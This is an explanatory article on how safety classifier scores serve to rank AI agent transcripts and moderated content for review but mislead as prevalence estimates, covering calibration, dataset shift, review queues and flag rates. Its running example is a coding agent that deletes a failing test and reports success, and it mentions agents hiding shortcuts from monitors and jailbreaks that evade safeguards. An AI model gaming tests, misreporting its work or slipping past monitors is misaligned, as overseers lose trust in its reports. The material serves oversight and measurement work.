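# When safety classifier scores can rank cases for review but cannot show how often misbehavior occurs

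## What does a classifier score tell you, and what are its two uses?

A safety classifier is a program that gives a score to a piece of material, such as a chatbot conversation, a social network post, or the record of an AI agent's work on a task. A higher score means the classifier rates misbehavior as more likely. AI developers and online platforms run classifiers over far more material than people could read, and they use the scores in two ways. For triage, reviewers open the highest-scoring items first. Analysts also count the high scores and report the result as the frequency of misbehavior, usually as a percentage of conversations or users.

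Ranking cases for review requires only that the scores put them in a good order. Estimating how often misbehavior occurs also requires known error rates, examples with human labels, or a random sample. This difference is easy to overlook because both uses start from the same scores.

### From text to label

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, and the agent deletes the test and reports success. A classifier gives the transcript a score of 0.83. This is above the company's threshold of 0.7, so the system flags the transcript and adds it to a review queue. A reviewer compares the agent's actions with the company's written policy and labels the transcript as misbehavior or no misbehavior. The company then treats that label as the truth, although reviewers make mistakes too. Most transcripts score below the threshold, and nobody looks at them.

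Commercial tools work the same way. OpenAI's moderation guide for developers describes a tool that returns, for each text or image, a yes-or-no field called "flagged" and a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. In one of the guide's examples, a single frame from a war movie scores above 0.8 for violence. The guide recommends using the flag for a first-pass decision and the scores for routing and human-review queues. It also warns that a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

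Many recent safety classifiers, known as guard models, are language models trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual way to compute a score from such a model. Developers take the raw values that the model assigns to those two words as its next word and rescale them to add up to 1. The rescaled value for "unsafe" is the score. It looks like a probability, but the procedure does not guarantee that it matches how often cases with that score are unsafe. Liu and colleagues excluded commercial moderation services from their study because those services' scores cannot simply be read as probabilities. Demortier (2016), in *Taking the Confusion out of the Confusion Matrix*, notes that a classifier score need not even lie between 0 and 1.

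### The two-by-two table

Imagine a company with 1,000,000 agent transcripts, of which 1,000 are truly bad. The company does not know this. Its classifier flags 80 percent of the bad transcripts and 1 percent of the fine ones. Every transcript then falls into one of four cells:

| | Truly bad | Truly fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |
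| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Five rates follow from the cells. In the general definitions, "positive" means that an item contains the misbehavior and "negative" that it does not.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all items that are truly positive | 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | share of truly positive items with a flag | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
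| False positive rate | share of truly negative items with a flag | 9,990 / 999,000 = 1% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are truly positive | 800 / 10,790 = 7.4% |
| Flag rate | share of all items with a flag | 10,790 / 1,000,000 = 1.08% |

Prevalence, sensitivity and the false positive rate together determine the rest of these numbers. Demortier stresses that prevalence is a property of the population, not the classifier. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are properties of the classifier, because each is calculated from only one column of the table and so doesn't depend on how many items the other column holds. Precision depends on both columns, so a classifier with respectable error rates can still produce mostly false flags when the misbehavior is rare. A footnote in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post about users in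 mental distress, compares this to medicine, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A classifier with 7.4 percent precision can still be useful for triage. A reviewer should expect to find about 74 bad transcripts in 1,000 flagged ones, compared with one in 1,000 chosen at random. Demortier's minimum condition for a useful classifier is that precision exceed prevalence, which is equivalent to sensitivity exceeding the false positive rate. Sensitivity minus the false positive rate is called Youden's J, and here it is 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags at random.

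All of this holds at one threshold. If the company raises the threshold, fewer items are flagged, and sensitivity and the false positive rate each fall or stay the same. The choice of threshold often depends on how many reviewers are available.

### Good order and honest numbers

A flag discards most of the information in a score. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) separates the information in a classifier's output into the decisions that result from a threshold, the size of the numbers, and their order. A classifier can get either of the last two right and the other entirely wrong. Two toy classifiers, adapted from *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023), illustrate this.

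The first toy classifier gives every one of the million transcripts a score of 0.001. The average score is then 0.1 percent, which is exactly the prevalence. But the scores can't help reviewers decide which transcripts to read first, because they are all the same. A team with time to read 1,000 transcripts would find one bad transcript on average, the same as if it had chosen them at random.

The second toy classifier gives every bad transcript a score of 0.99 and every fine one 0.60. The ranking is perfect, because reviewers who start with the highest scores see all 1,000 bad transcripts before any fine ones. But the average score is about 0.60, so anyone who read the scores as probabilities would conclude that about 600,000 transcripts were bad.

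A classifier is calibrated if, among the items it scores 0.8, 80 percent are truly positive, and so on for every score it gives. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, where S is the score and Y = 1 for a truly positive item. The first toy classifier is calibrated, but the second fails badly, because it gives 999,000 transcripts a score of 0.60 and none of them is bad. The second does rank items well. Ranking quality is often measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The second toy classifier has an AUC of 1, while the first has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Petersen and colleagues call calibration and ranking quality "fully orthogonal". *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) proves that any rescaling of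 the scores that keeps their order leaves the AUC unchanged.

The first toy classifier's average score is right only because someone already knew the prevalence and wrote it in. If next month's traffic contained twice as many bad transcripts, the classifier would still return 0.001 for every transcript, and it would no longer be calibrated.

Real guard models resemble the second toy classifier more than the first, though they are less extreme. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them on sets of prompts and responses not used to train them. Qwen3Guard was best at ranking, with an average of 94.06 out of 100 on a measure that summarizes precision and sensitivity over all thresholds. LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model, scored 92.66 but was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.0875 compared with Qwen3Guard's 0.1384. This error is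 calculated by grouping predictions by confidence, finding the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averaging the gaps, with larger groups counting for more.

Even the smaller figure is an average gap of almost nine percentage points, while the prevalence in the running example is a tenth of one point. The comparison is rough, because a benchmark's builders largely decide how many unsafe items it contains, and the error measured there may not carry over to live traffic. Still, it illustrates how even a small error can obscure how often a rare event occurs.

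The same problem occurs in medicine. *Calibration*, a paper on predicting patients' risks, notes that an algorithm can separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones well even if it overestimates everyone's risk. It adds that researchers check calibration far less often than they check how well an algorithm separates patients.

### When the population changes

Calibration is always relative to a particular set of items. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) defines it this way and notes that a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated on two sets with different prevalence. Error rates have a similar weakness, because a company measures them on one set of labelled items and applies them to another set that may differ. Such a difference is called dataset shift, and its main forms differ in what changes and what stays the same.

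Under label shift, prevalence changes while positives and negatives each look the same as before. Suppose a faulty update makes a coding agent delete tests three times as often, but each deletion looks like the old ones, so the company now has 3,000 bad transcripts in a million. Sensitivity is still 80 percent and the false positive rate is still 1 percent, but precision rises from 7.4 to 19.4 percent, so any probability the company had attached to a flag is out of date.

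Under covariate shift, the mix of items changes while the chance that a given item is positive stays the same. For example, if the company starts selling its agent to banks, long transcripts of database work might go from rare to common, while a given kind of database transcript remains as likely to be bad as it was last year. Prevalence may still change if database work is riskier than average. The false positive rate may also change, for instance if legitimate database work involves many deletions that the classifier scores as suspicious.

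Concept shift is a change in the relation between items and their labels. A new policy can cause it overnight. For example, if the old policy allowed deleting a test with the user's agreement and the new one always forbids it, the same transcript gets a different label. Changes in agents' behavior can cause concept shift more slowly. If agents stop mentioning shortcuts they used to announce, a transcript that reads as harmless is less likely to be harmless than before.

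Liu and colleagues tested guard models on jailbreaks, which are prompts reworded to slip past a model's safeguards. One guard model, WildGuard, distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones very well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 92.8 percent. But its calibration error on the same prompts was 34.9 percent, compared with an average of 14.4 percent on seven other prompt sets. Liu and colleagues suspect that the jailbreaks' unusual wording caused the higher error.

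The scores can also change when traffic and policy stay the same. OpenAI's moderation guide says that the company plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and that policies relying on the model's scores may therefore need recalibration.

### One case of what?

"Misbehavior occurs in 0.1 percent of cases" is meaningless until someone defines a case. Suppose each of the 1,000 bad transcripts contains one bad step, and the average transcript has 50 steps. Prevalence is then 0.1 percent by transcript and 0.002 percent by step. If the million transcripts come from 50,000 users, and 200 of those users account for all the bad ones, prevalence is 0.4 percent by user. Social networks can also measure prevalence by view, because a million people may see one forbidden post and nobody may see another. The right unit depends on the purpose. A team that trains the agent may care about steps, while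 a team worried about harm to customers will probably care about users.

A published figure can change greatly depending on whether it counts users or messages, as OpenAI's post on sensitive conversations shows. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, seven times the figure for messages, which was about 0.01 percent. For suicide, the definition changes along with the unit. The post reports that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 percent of messages contained "explicit or implicit" indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Because the definitions differ, the ratio of these two figures is not very informative. OpenAI also cautions that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the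 numbers.

Definitions of misbehavior vary even more widely than units. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports misbehavior in 29.2 percent of roughly 43,000 runs of coding agents at Meta. The largest category, at about 16 percent of runs, is failure to follow the user's instructions. Failed tool calls, such as those with invalid arguments, are next at 14 percent. Agents stuck in loops count as well. These problems are a nuisance for programmers and sensible for Meta to track, but they have little to do with sabotage, deception or other misbehavior that a safety team would report to a regulator. The 29.2 percent is also a flag rate in the terms used above, because it counts runs that Meta's classifiers detected.

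Even with a written definition, people can disagree about whether a case fits it. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether the model's responses in mental health conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time.

### Which items first, and how many in all?

A reviewer who has time to read only 500 transcripts can use classifier scores to choose which 500. Only the order of the scores matters for this choice, and the order near the top matters most. If a transcript near the top was flagged by mistake, the reviewer can open it and see that nothing is wrong quickly and with little effort.

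The head of the safety team may want to know how many of the million transcripts are bad, and for that purpose it doesn't matter how any single transcript is classified. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2021) contrasts "finding the needle in the haystack" with "characterising the haystack". The second task has its own branch of machine learning, quantification, which estimates the share of each class in a set of items without trying to label each item correctly.

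The most obvious way to answer the second question is to count the flagged transcripts and report the flag rate as the prevalence. Researchers in quantification call this classify and count, and they use it mainly as a baseline for better methods to beat. González and colleagues explain that it inherits the classifier's bias, so it overestimates prevalence when false positives outnumber missed cases. In the running example, the classifier produces 9,990 false positives and misses 200 cases, so classify and count gives 10,790 bad transcripts when there are actually 1,000.

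## Why can a badly calibrated score still put the right cases first?

A review queue depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a company passes every score through a strictly increasing function h, meaning that a higher input always gives a higher output. Then h(a) > h(b) exactly when a > b, so every transcript keeps its place in the queue. The top k transcripts stay the same, and so does the precision among them, which is the share that are truly bad.

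The ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, doesn't change either. A threshold of h(t) on the new scores picks out the same items as a threshold of t on the old ones. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, a theoretical paper on learning to rank, makes this point for any strictly increasing function. The area under the curve (AUC) therefore stays the same too. Rounding scores to one decimal place is not strictly increasing, so it creates ties. If reviewers run out of time partway through a group of tied transcripts, which of those they read is left to chance.

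Scores can change a lot without changing the order of the cases. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators on seven sets of about 200 items, each roughly half harmful and half benign. All six models were overconfident, so Hu corrected their scores with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score, log(p/(1 − p)) for a score p, by a single number. The best divisor ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 across the models. With a divisor of 9, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62. Calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but every item kept its label and its place in the order.

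The choice of training objective can also make calibration much worse while barely changing the ranking. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, trained toxicity classifiers on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. When they switched to focal loss, a training objective that gives hard examples more weight, the calibration error of their basic classifier rose from 0.0245 to 0.1486. Its AUC, which measures ranking quality, only fell from 0.9734 to 0.9730. However, focal loss improved the calibration of one of their other classifiers on the same comments.

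### The best possible order

Rescaling can't harm an order, but we still need to know which order is best. To find out, we can take the million transcripts from the running example and split the flagged ones into two bands by score. A band's likelihood ratio is the share of bad transcripts that fall into it divided by the share of fine transcripts that do.

| Score | Share of bad transcripts | Share of fine transcripts | Likelihood ratio | Bad transcripts / all transcripts in band |
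|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 40% | 0.1% | 400 | 400 / 1,399 = 28.6% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 40% | 0.9% | 44 | 400 / 9,391 = 4.3% |
| Below 0.7 | 20% | 99% | 0.2 | 200 / 989,210 = 0.02% |

A team with time for 1,000 reviews would find about 286 bad transcripts by reviewing only the top band, about 43 by reviewing only the middle band, and 74 by reviewing flagged transcripts at random.

Reading transcripts in order of likelihood ratio, highest first, maximizes the expected number of bad ones among the first k read. The expected number of bad transcripts in any set is the sum of their probabilities of being bad. If a set leaves out a transcript with a higher probability than one it includes, swapping the two raises the sum, so the best set of k contains the k highest probabilities. By Bayes' theorem, a transcript's odds of being bad, given its score, equal the odds in the whole population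 multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The population's odds are the same for every transcript, so ordering by likelihood ratio is the same as ordering by probability.

*Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* proves a more general version with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the most powerful statistical test. If a score orders items by their true probability, no other score has a higher ROC curve at any point. That order is therefore best whether reviewers have time to read 50 transcripts or 50,000.

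Any score that is a strictly increasing function of the likelihood ratio puts cases in the same order as the ratio itself, even if the score is badly calibrated. But real classifiers only approximate that order. If a classifier gives high scores to transcripts in which the agent merely discusses deleting tests, the order is wrong, and applying an increasing function to the scores can't fix it.

The swapping argument also assumes that the value of reading one transcript doesn't depend on which others the team reads. In *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, Robertson (1977) examined the same rule for document search and concluded that it holds under certain assumptions but fails otherwise. The main difficulty, in Robertson's view, is that the rule considers each document separately. For a safety team, the equivalent problem is duplication. If one faulty update produces 600 nearly identical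 bad transcripts, they may fill most of the queue, and the reviewers will probably learn little after the first ten.

### What a change in prevalence does to the scores

The same use of Bayes' theorem explains why a classifier can keep its order when misbehavior becomes rarer. Let π be the prevalence, and let f₁(s) and f₀(s) be the shares of positive and negative items that receive the score s. Then

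odds of being positive at score s = π/(1 − π) × f₁(s)/f₀(s).

Under label shift, f₁ and f₀ stay the same and only the prevalence changes, from π to π′. Dividing the new odds by the old ones cancels the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × c, where c = [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

The constant c is positive and does not depend on s, so multiplying the odds at every score by c changes every probability but does not change their order. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) derives this identity, and *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives an equivalent formula for any number of classes.

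Saerens and colleagues considered cases such as a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A classifier trained on those people gives probabilities that suit a population that is half sick. Safety classifiers can have the same problem, since about half the examples in benchmarks like Hu's are harmful.

Suppose a score of 0.9 is exactly right at 50 percent prevalence. The odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9. If prevalence in live traffic is 0.1 percent, c is (0.001/0.999)/(0.5/0.5) = 1/999. The new odds are 9/999, or about 0.009, a probability of about 0.9 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other scores.

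| Probability at 50% prevalence | Probability at 1% prevalence | Probability at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 50% |

The values in each column rise from top to bottom, so the review order is the same at all three prevalences. But a team that expected 90% of transcripts scoring 0.9 to be bad would find that fewer than 1% were.

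Label shift adds the same constant to every score on the log-odds scale. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the log-odds therefore keeps its size, while the error in the probability may grow or shrink. For example, a classifier that doubles the true odds gives 90 percent where the truth is 82 percent. At 0.1 percent prevalence, the corrected score is 0.89 percent and the truth is 0.45 percent. The gap has shrunk from eight percentage points to less than half a point, but the score is now about twice the true probability, which is worse for estimating prevalence.

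All this depends on positives and negatives each looking the same as they did in the training data. Saerens and colleagues note that this holds if developers chose the training examples only by their labels. A company that gets its positives from testers who try to provoke misbehavior and its negatives from ordinary traffic probably does not meet this condition.

The condition can also fail because one label covers several kinds of misbehavior. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* warns that corrections for a new prevalence may fail when the mix of cases within a class changes. Suppose a new kind of misbehavior becomes dominant in the running example and mostly scores between 0.7 and 0.9. The middle band now holds 76 percent of bad transcripts and the top band only 4 percent. The likelihood ratio becomes 84 for the middle band and 40 for the top band, so reviewers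 should read the middle band first. Sensitivity is still 80 percent and the false positive rate is still 1 percent, so a team that monitored only those two rates would not notice the change.

### When a queue needs more than order

Many companies run several classifiers, each trained for one kind of misbehavior, and put everything into one queue. Each classifier may rank its own items perfectly, but that says nothing about how an item from one compares with an item from another. Imagine that one classifier looks for deleted tests and another for leaked customer data. Each gives two different scores, with 500 transcripts at each score:

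| Classifier | Score | Truly bad | Bad transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted tests | 0.95 | 10% | 50 |
| Deleted tests | 0.80 | 2% | 10 |
| Leaked data | 0.60 | 50% | 250 |
| Leaked data | 0.40 | 20% | 100 |

Both classifiers order their own transcripts correctly. But if the team merges the two queues by raw score and reads the top 1,000 transcripts, all of them come from the deleted-test classifier, and only 60 are bad. If the team had read 1,000 from the leak classifier instead, it would have found 350 bad ones. Even with a crude rule that gives each classifier half of the reviewers' time, it would have found 300.

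*Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at Meta in which many risk models, some trained and some handwritten, score each post for different violations. Meta first gave each type of violation a fixed share of reviewers, and later moved to one general model for all types. The system in the paper goes back to separate models, whose scores "may not be directly comparable". It uses reviewers' decisions to rescale each model's scores, with a separate factor for each range of scores, and takes the highest rescaled score for each post.

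Meta tested this system against the older general model in August 2021, in an experiment with about 2.1 million reviews. With the same number of reviewers, the new system did 13 percent better on Meta's measure of the value of removing harmful posts (95 percent confidence interval from 0.9 to 25.2 percent). The experiment didn't isolate the benefit of making scores comparable, because the older system used a single model and the new one had other advantages, such as updating every five minutes.

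Meta's measure of value illustrates another need for real probabilities. It multiplies a post's severity by its predicted future views plus a constant, so a very severe post can come before a popular but milder one. When a queue combines probability with severity, the size of the scores matters as well as their order, so label shift can reverse the order of expected harm even when it preserves the order of the probabilities. Suppose transcript X has a score of 0.9, and transcript Y has a score of 0.6 but would be twice as harmful. If the scores are correct probabilities, Y comes first, because 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 is more than 0.9. At 0.1 percent prevalence, the same scores correspond to probabilities of 0.89 percent and 0.15 percent, and X comes first, because 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 is less than 0.89.

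Probabilities also matter for deciding when to stop reviewing. A team that reads 1,000 transcripts every day can do without them, but a team deciding whether to read the next hundred needs to know how likely those are to be bad. It can estimate this roughly from its recent reviews and stop when the share of bad transcripts falls too low. But it can't safely reuse a score cutoff chosen on older data. Lykouris and Weng (2024), who modeled content moderation by AI and humans together, criticize fixed thresholds for ignoring uncertainty in the AI's estimates and changes in workload and reviewer capacity.

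Choi examined a method that uses labelled data to choose a cutoff so that, on average, at most 10 percent of the selected items are false finds. Choi calculated that if 20 percent of the labelled items are negative but 80 percent of the new items are, the share of false finds can approach 40 percent. In a test on 9,980 molecules, the method looked for highly soluble ones using a score with an AUC of 0.90, and 39 percent of its selections were false finds. Basing the cutoff on 500 randomly chosen and labelled molecules from the new population reduced that share to 8 percent, but the method then found only 15 percent of the soluble molecules instead of 72 percent. The ranking was equally good both times, so the difference came from the cutoff.

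A single classifier can cause the same problem as two badly merged ones if the same score means different things for different groups or languages. The table above would look the same if one classifier gave inflated scores to English transcripts and low scores to Thai ones. Reviewers would spend all their time on English, even if the classifier ranked the transcripts within each language perfectly. Subject matter can also distort scores and put the wrong posts at the front of the queue. In Hu's tests, two models flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents, while a third failed to flag a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

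### When the order itself changes

*Shift Happens* (2021) explains that covariate shift can hurt the ranking from any classifier that falls short of the best possible one, even though the chance that a given item is positive stays the same. This happens because a real classifier gives the same score to items with different true probabilities.

Suppose that 90 percent of transcripts with a score of 0.8 are ordinary coding tasks, of which 20 percent are bad, and the rest are database work, of which 1 percent is bad. Overall, 18.1 percent of transcripts with that score are bad, compared with 5 percent of those with a score of 0.6. The company then signs up many banks, and database work grows to 90 percent of the transcripts that score 0.8. Now only 2.9 percent of them are bad. If 5 percent of the transcripts that score 0.6 are still bad, reviewers should read the 0.6 group first, even though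 no kind of transcript has become more or less risky.

Concept shift can damage the ranking more directly. *Shift Happens* calls it hard to adapt to in general because the form of the change is unknown. Avadhanula and colleagues describe a wave of racist comments about Black football players after the final of the European Championship. The comments used emojis that were harmless in other contexts. Retraining the existing models would have taken too long, so Meta added a handwritten rule to detect those emojis together with talk of football.

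Kivlichan and colleagues measured how much worse a classifier can rank comments in a new setting. Their basic classifier had an AUC of 0.97 on the Wikipedia comments but only 0.78 on comments from about 50 English-language news sites. Yet its calibration error fell by almost half, from 0.0245 to 0.0128. This was probably because only 2.5 percent of the news comments were toxic, compared with 9.6 percent on Wikipedia, so a classifier that gave almost everything a low score was nearly always right. A company that tracked only calibration error would have thought its classifier had improved, even though it had become much worse at ranking comments for review.

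### Measuring the top of the queue

The AUC is a poor guide to triage when reviewers read only a small part of the queue, because it covers the whole ranking. Imagine two classifiers for the million transcripts with 1,000 bad ones:

- Classifier C puts 500 of the bad transcripts above every fine one and scatters the other 500 at random. Its AUC is 0.75.
- Classifier D puts all 1,000 bad transcripts together, just below the highest-scoring 1 percent of the fine ones. Its AUC is 0.99.

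A team that reads the top 1,000 transcripts finds about 500 bad ones with classifier C and none with classifier D, because D ranks 9,990 fine transcripts above the first bad one. D would be far better for a team that could read 11,000.

For rare events, researchers often recommend replacing the AUC with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which plots precision against sensitivity at every threshold. McDermott, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this advice is right in some cases but for the wrong reason. Swapping two neighboring items that were in the wrong order raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the AUPRC more near the top. The choice should therefore depend on how people will use the ranking rather than on how rare the positives are. If they will follow up only the top few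 items, the AUPRC is closer to what they need. If missing a case is very harmful, as in cancer screening, corrections further down may matter more.

The AUPRC can also favor groups in which positives are common, because their items tend to fill the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5 percent and 1 percent and an AUC of about 0.85 in each. They repeatedly made random changes to the order and kept the best one. Choosing by AUPRC improved the ranking for the high-prevalence group and worsened it for the other, while choosing by AUC improved it for both. The effect was milder and less consistent on four real data sets.

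A team that knows how many items it can review can more simply measure precision among that many of the highest-scoring items in recent traffic. Sensitivity at a very low false positive rate is also informative. In the running example, a false positive rate of 1 percent produces 9,990 false flags, so the relevant rates for a team that can review 1,000 items are closer to 0.1 percent.

### The highest scores or the most uncertain ones?

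Reviewers usually start with the highest scores, but they could also start with the cases where the classifier is least sure. Kivlichan and colleagues compared the two strategies in a simulation with the Wikipedia and news comments. A classifier labelled every comment as toxic or not, and an error-free simulated moderator corrected a fixed share of the labels. This share ranged from 0.1 to 20 percent. One strategy sent the moderator the comments with the highest toxicity scores. The other sent those with scores closest to 0.5, which have the highest values of p(1 − p), where p is the score.

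The researchers defined review efficiency as the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would have labelled wrongly. The accuracy of the whole system is the classifier's own accuracy plus the product of the share of comments reviewed and the review efficiency. For instance, if a classifier is right 96 percent of the time, and a moderator reviews 2 percent of all comments and corrects 40 percent of those reviewed, accuracy rises to 96.8 percent.

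Reviewing the most uncertain comments generally worked better than reviewing those with the highest toxicity scores. Kivlichan and colleagues report that it raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, the combined system's AUC by about 0.01 and its AUPRC by about 0.05. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the review strategy improved the combined AUC more than any change to the model did. But the uncertainty strategy caught more of the classifier's errors only until the moderator had reviewed about 15 percent of comments on Wikipedia, or about 2 percent on the news sites, where toxic comments were rarer. Beyond those points, the toxicity strategy caught more.

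These results depend on what happens to comments that nobody reviews. In the simulation, the classifier's label stands for those comments, so reviewing one that it already labels correctly and confidently achieves little. A safety team that investigates agents, however, often acts on a transcript only after a person has confirmed the misbehavior. That team benefits from reviewing a high-scoring transcript that turns out to be bad, even though the classifier was right about it. The researchers suggest trying a mixture of high-scoring and uncertain cases when a moderator must approve every removal. They also note that they didn't test the strategies with real moderators, who make mistakes and may find some comments harder to judge than others.

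The uncertainty strategy depends on which cases score near 0.5, as well as on their order. If a classifier's scores are correct at 50 percent prevalence and the true prevalence is 0.1 percent, a case with an even chance of being bad has a score of 0.999. Only one in a thousand of the transcripts that score near 0.5 would be bad, so a reviewer who looked there would read mostly harmless ones. Hu found that sending the least confident half of the items to reviewers lowered the error rate on the rest for every model, in one case from 17.3 to 8.4 percent. But half of Hu's items were harmful, so the midpoint was a more sensible place to look than it would be in live traffic.

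### When an uncalibrated score is good enough

A team can reasonably use an uncalibrated score for triage if it has one classifier, a fixed amount of reviewing time, and cases of similar severity. The scores should also mean roughly the same thing across languages and types of task, and the team should check regularly that high-scoring cases are still bad more often than lower-scoring ones. If the team combines scores from several classifiers or weighs severity, it first needs to put the scores on a common scale, which takes labelled examples.

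A ranked review queue also needs a plan for the items that never reach the top. In the running example, a team that reads 1,000 transcripts from the top band finds about 286 bad ones and leaves about 714 unread. If the company does nothing about unread transcripts, it has in effect used the classifier to clear them. Meta's system reduces this problem by keeping posts in the pool and ranking them again whenever a reviewer becomes free, so a post that starts to spread can still move up. The system also gives extra priority to posts in score ranges with few labels, because a post's true severity is known only after someone reviews it.

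Without some such exploration, a type of misbehavior that always gets low scores can go unnoticed, and the reviewed cases are a biased sample of all traffic. Reading a few random unflagged transcripts is sensible, but it can easily give false reassurance. Only 200 of the 989,210 unflagged transcripts in the example are bad, so a random sample of 500 would contain 0.1 bad ones on average. The team would most likely find nothing, even though it had missed a fifth of all the misbehavior.

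## What does a flag rate measure?

A classifier's flag rate is the number of flagged transcripts divided by the total number of transcripts, so anyone who can see the classifier's output can calculate it without reading any of them. But the rate depends on how common the misbehavior is, how much of it the classifier catches, and how often the classifier flags harmless transcripts.

To see how these combine, split the transcripts into bad ones and fine ones. The classifier flags a share of the bad ones equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the fine ones equal to its false positive rate. Weighting each share by the size of its group gives

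flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate.

In the running example, the flag rate is 0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.0008 + 0.00999 = 0.01079, or 1.08 percent, almost eleven times the true prevalence of 0.1 percent. Most flags are false alarms (the second term), so precision is only 7.4 percent.

Medical researchers apply the same formula when they use a diagnostic code as a proxy for a disease. In an example from *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, 10 percent of patients have the condition, and the test has a sensitivity of 70 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent. True positives are then 7 percent of all patients and false positives are 9 percent, so the apparent prevalence is 16 percent.

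Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives a shorter version:

flag rate = false positive rate + J × prevalence,

where J is Youden's J, or 0.79 in the example. The false positive rate sets a floor, and misbehavior can only add to it. If every agent behaved perfectly next month, the classifier would still flag 10,000 transcripts in a million, compared with 10,790 now.

### Too high, too low, or right by accident

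Whether false alarms outnumber missed cases, which makes the flag rate too high, or the reverse depends on prevalence. The table uses the error rates of the running example:

| True prevalence | Flag rate | Flag rate divided by prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.08% | 10.8 |
| 1% | 1.79% | 1.8 |
| 4.76% | 4.76% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 8.9% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 40.5% | 0.81 |

False positives and misses cancel out when prevalence equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate, which here is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20) = 4.76 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this point for language models that judge whether other models' answers are correct. If a judge accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones, its errors cancel out when the model being judged is 75 percent accurate.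 The judge's raw scores are therefore too high for models below 75 percent accuracy and too low for models above it.

The prevalence of serious misbehavior is usually far below the crossing point, and in that range the false positive rate matters much more than sensitivity. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest in which a language model labels a daily sample of posts. They calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1 percent, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of the measured positives false. With a sensitivity of 90 percent, the measured prevalence is 90 percent too high. False positives can inflate the measured prevalence by any factor if violations are rare enough, whereas a labeler that misses half of all violations lowers it by only half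 of the true value.

A highly accurate classifier can still have a flag rate many times the prevalence. Biswas and Mukherjee (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, prove that the gap between the flag rate and the prevalence is never larger than the classifier's error rate. The classifier in the running example is wrong on 10,190 transcripts in a million, so it is 98.98 percent accurate and its flag rate must be within 1.02 percentage points of the prevalence. But the prevalence is only 0.1 percent, about a tenth of that margin. A program that never flagged anything would be more accurate, at 99.9 percent, and would report no misbehavior.

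The company can also change the flag rate by moving the threshold. With the score bands from the previous section, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 leaves 1,399 transcripts flagged and lowers the flag rate from 1.08 to 0.14 percent, though the transcripts and the agents' behavior are the same. *Evaluation Evaluation a Monte Carlo study* (2015) notes that the experimenter controls the share of positive outputs but not the prevalence.

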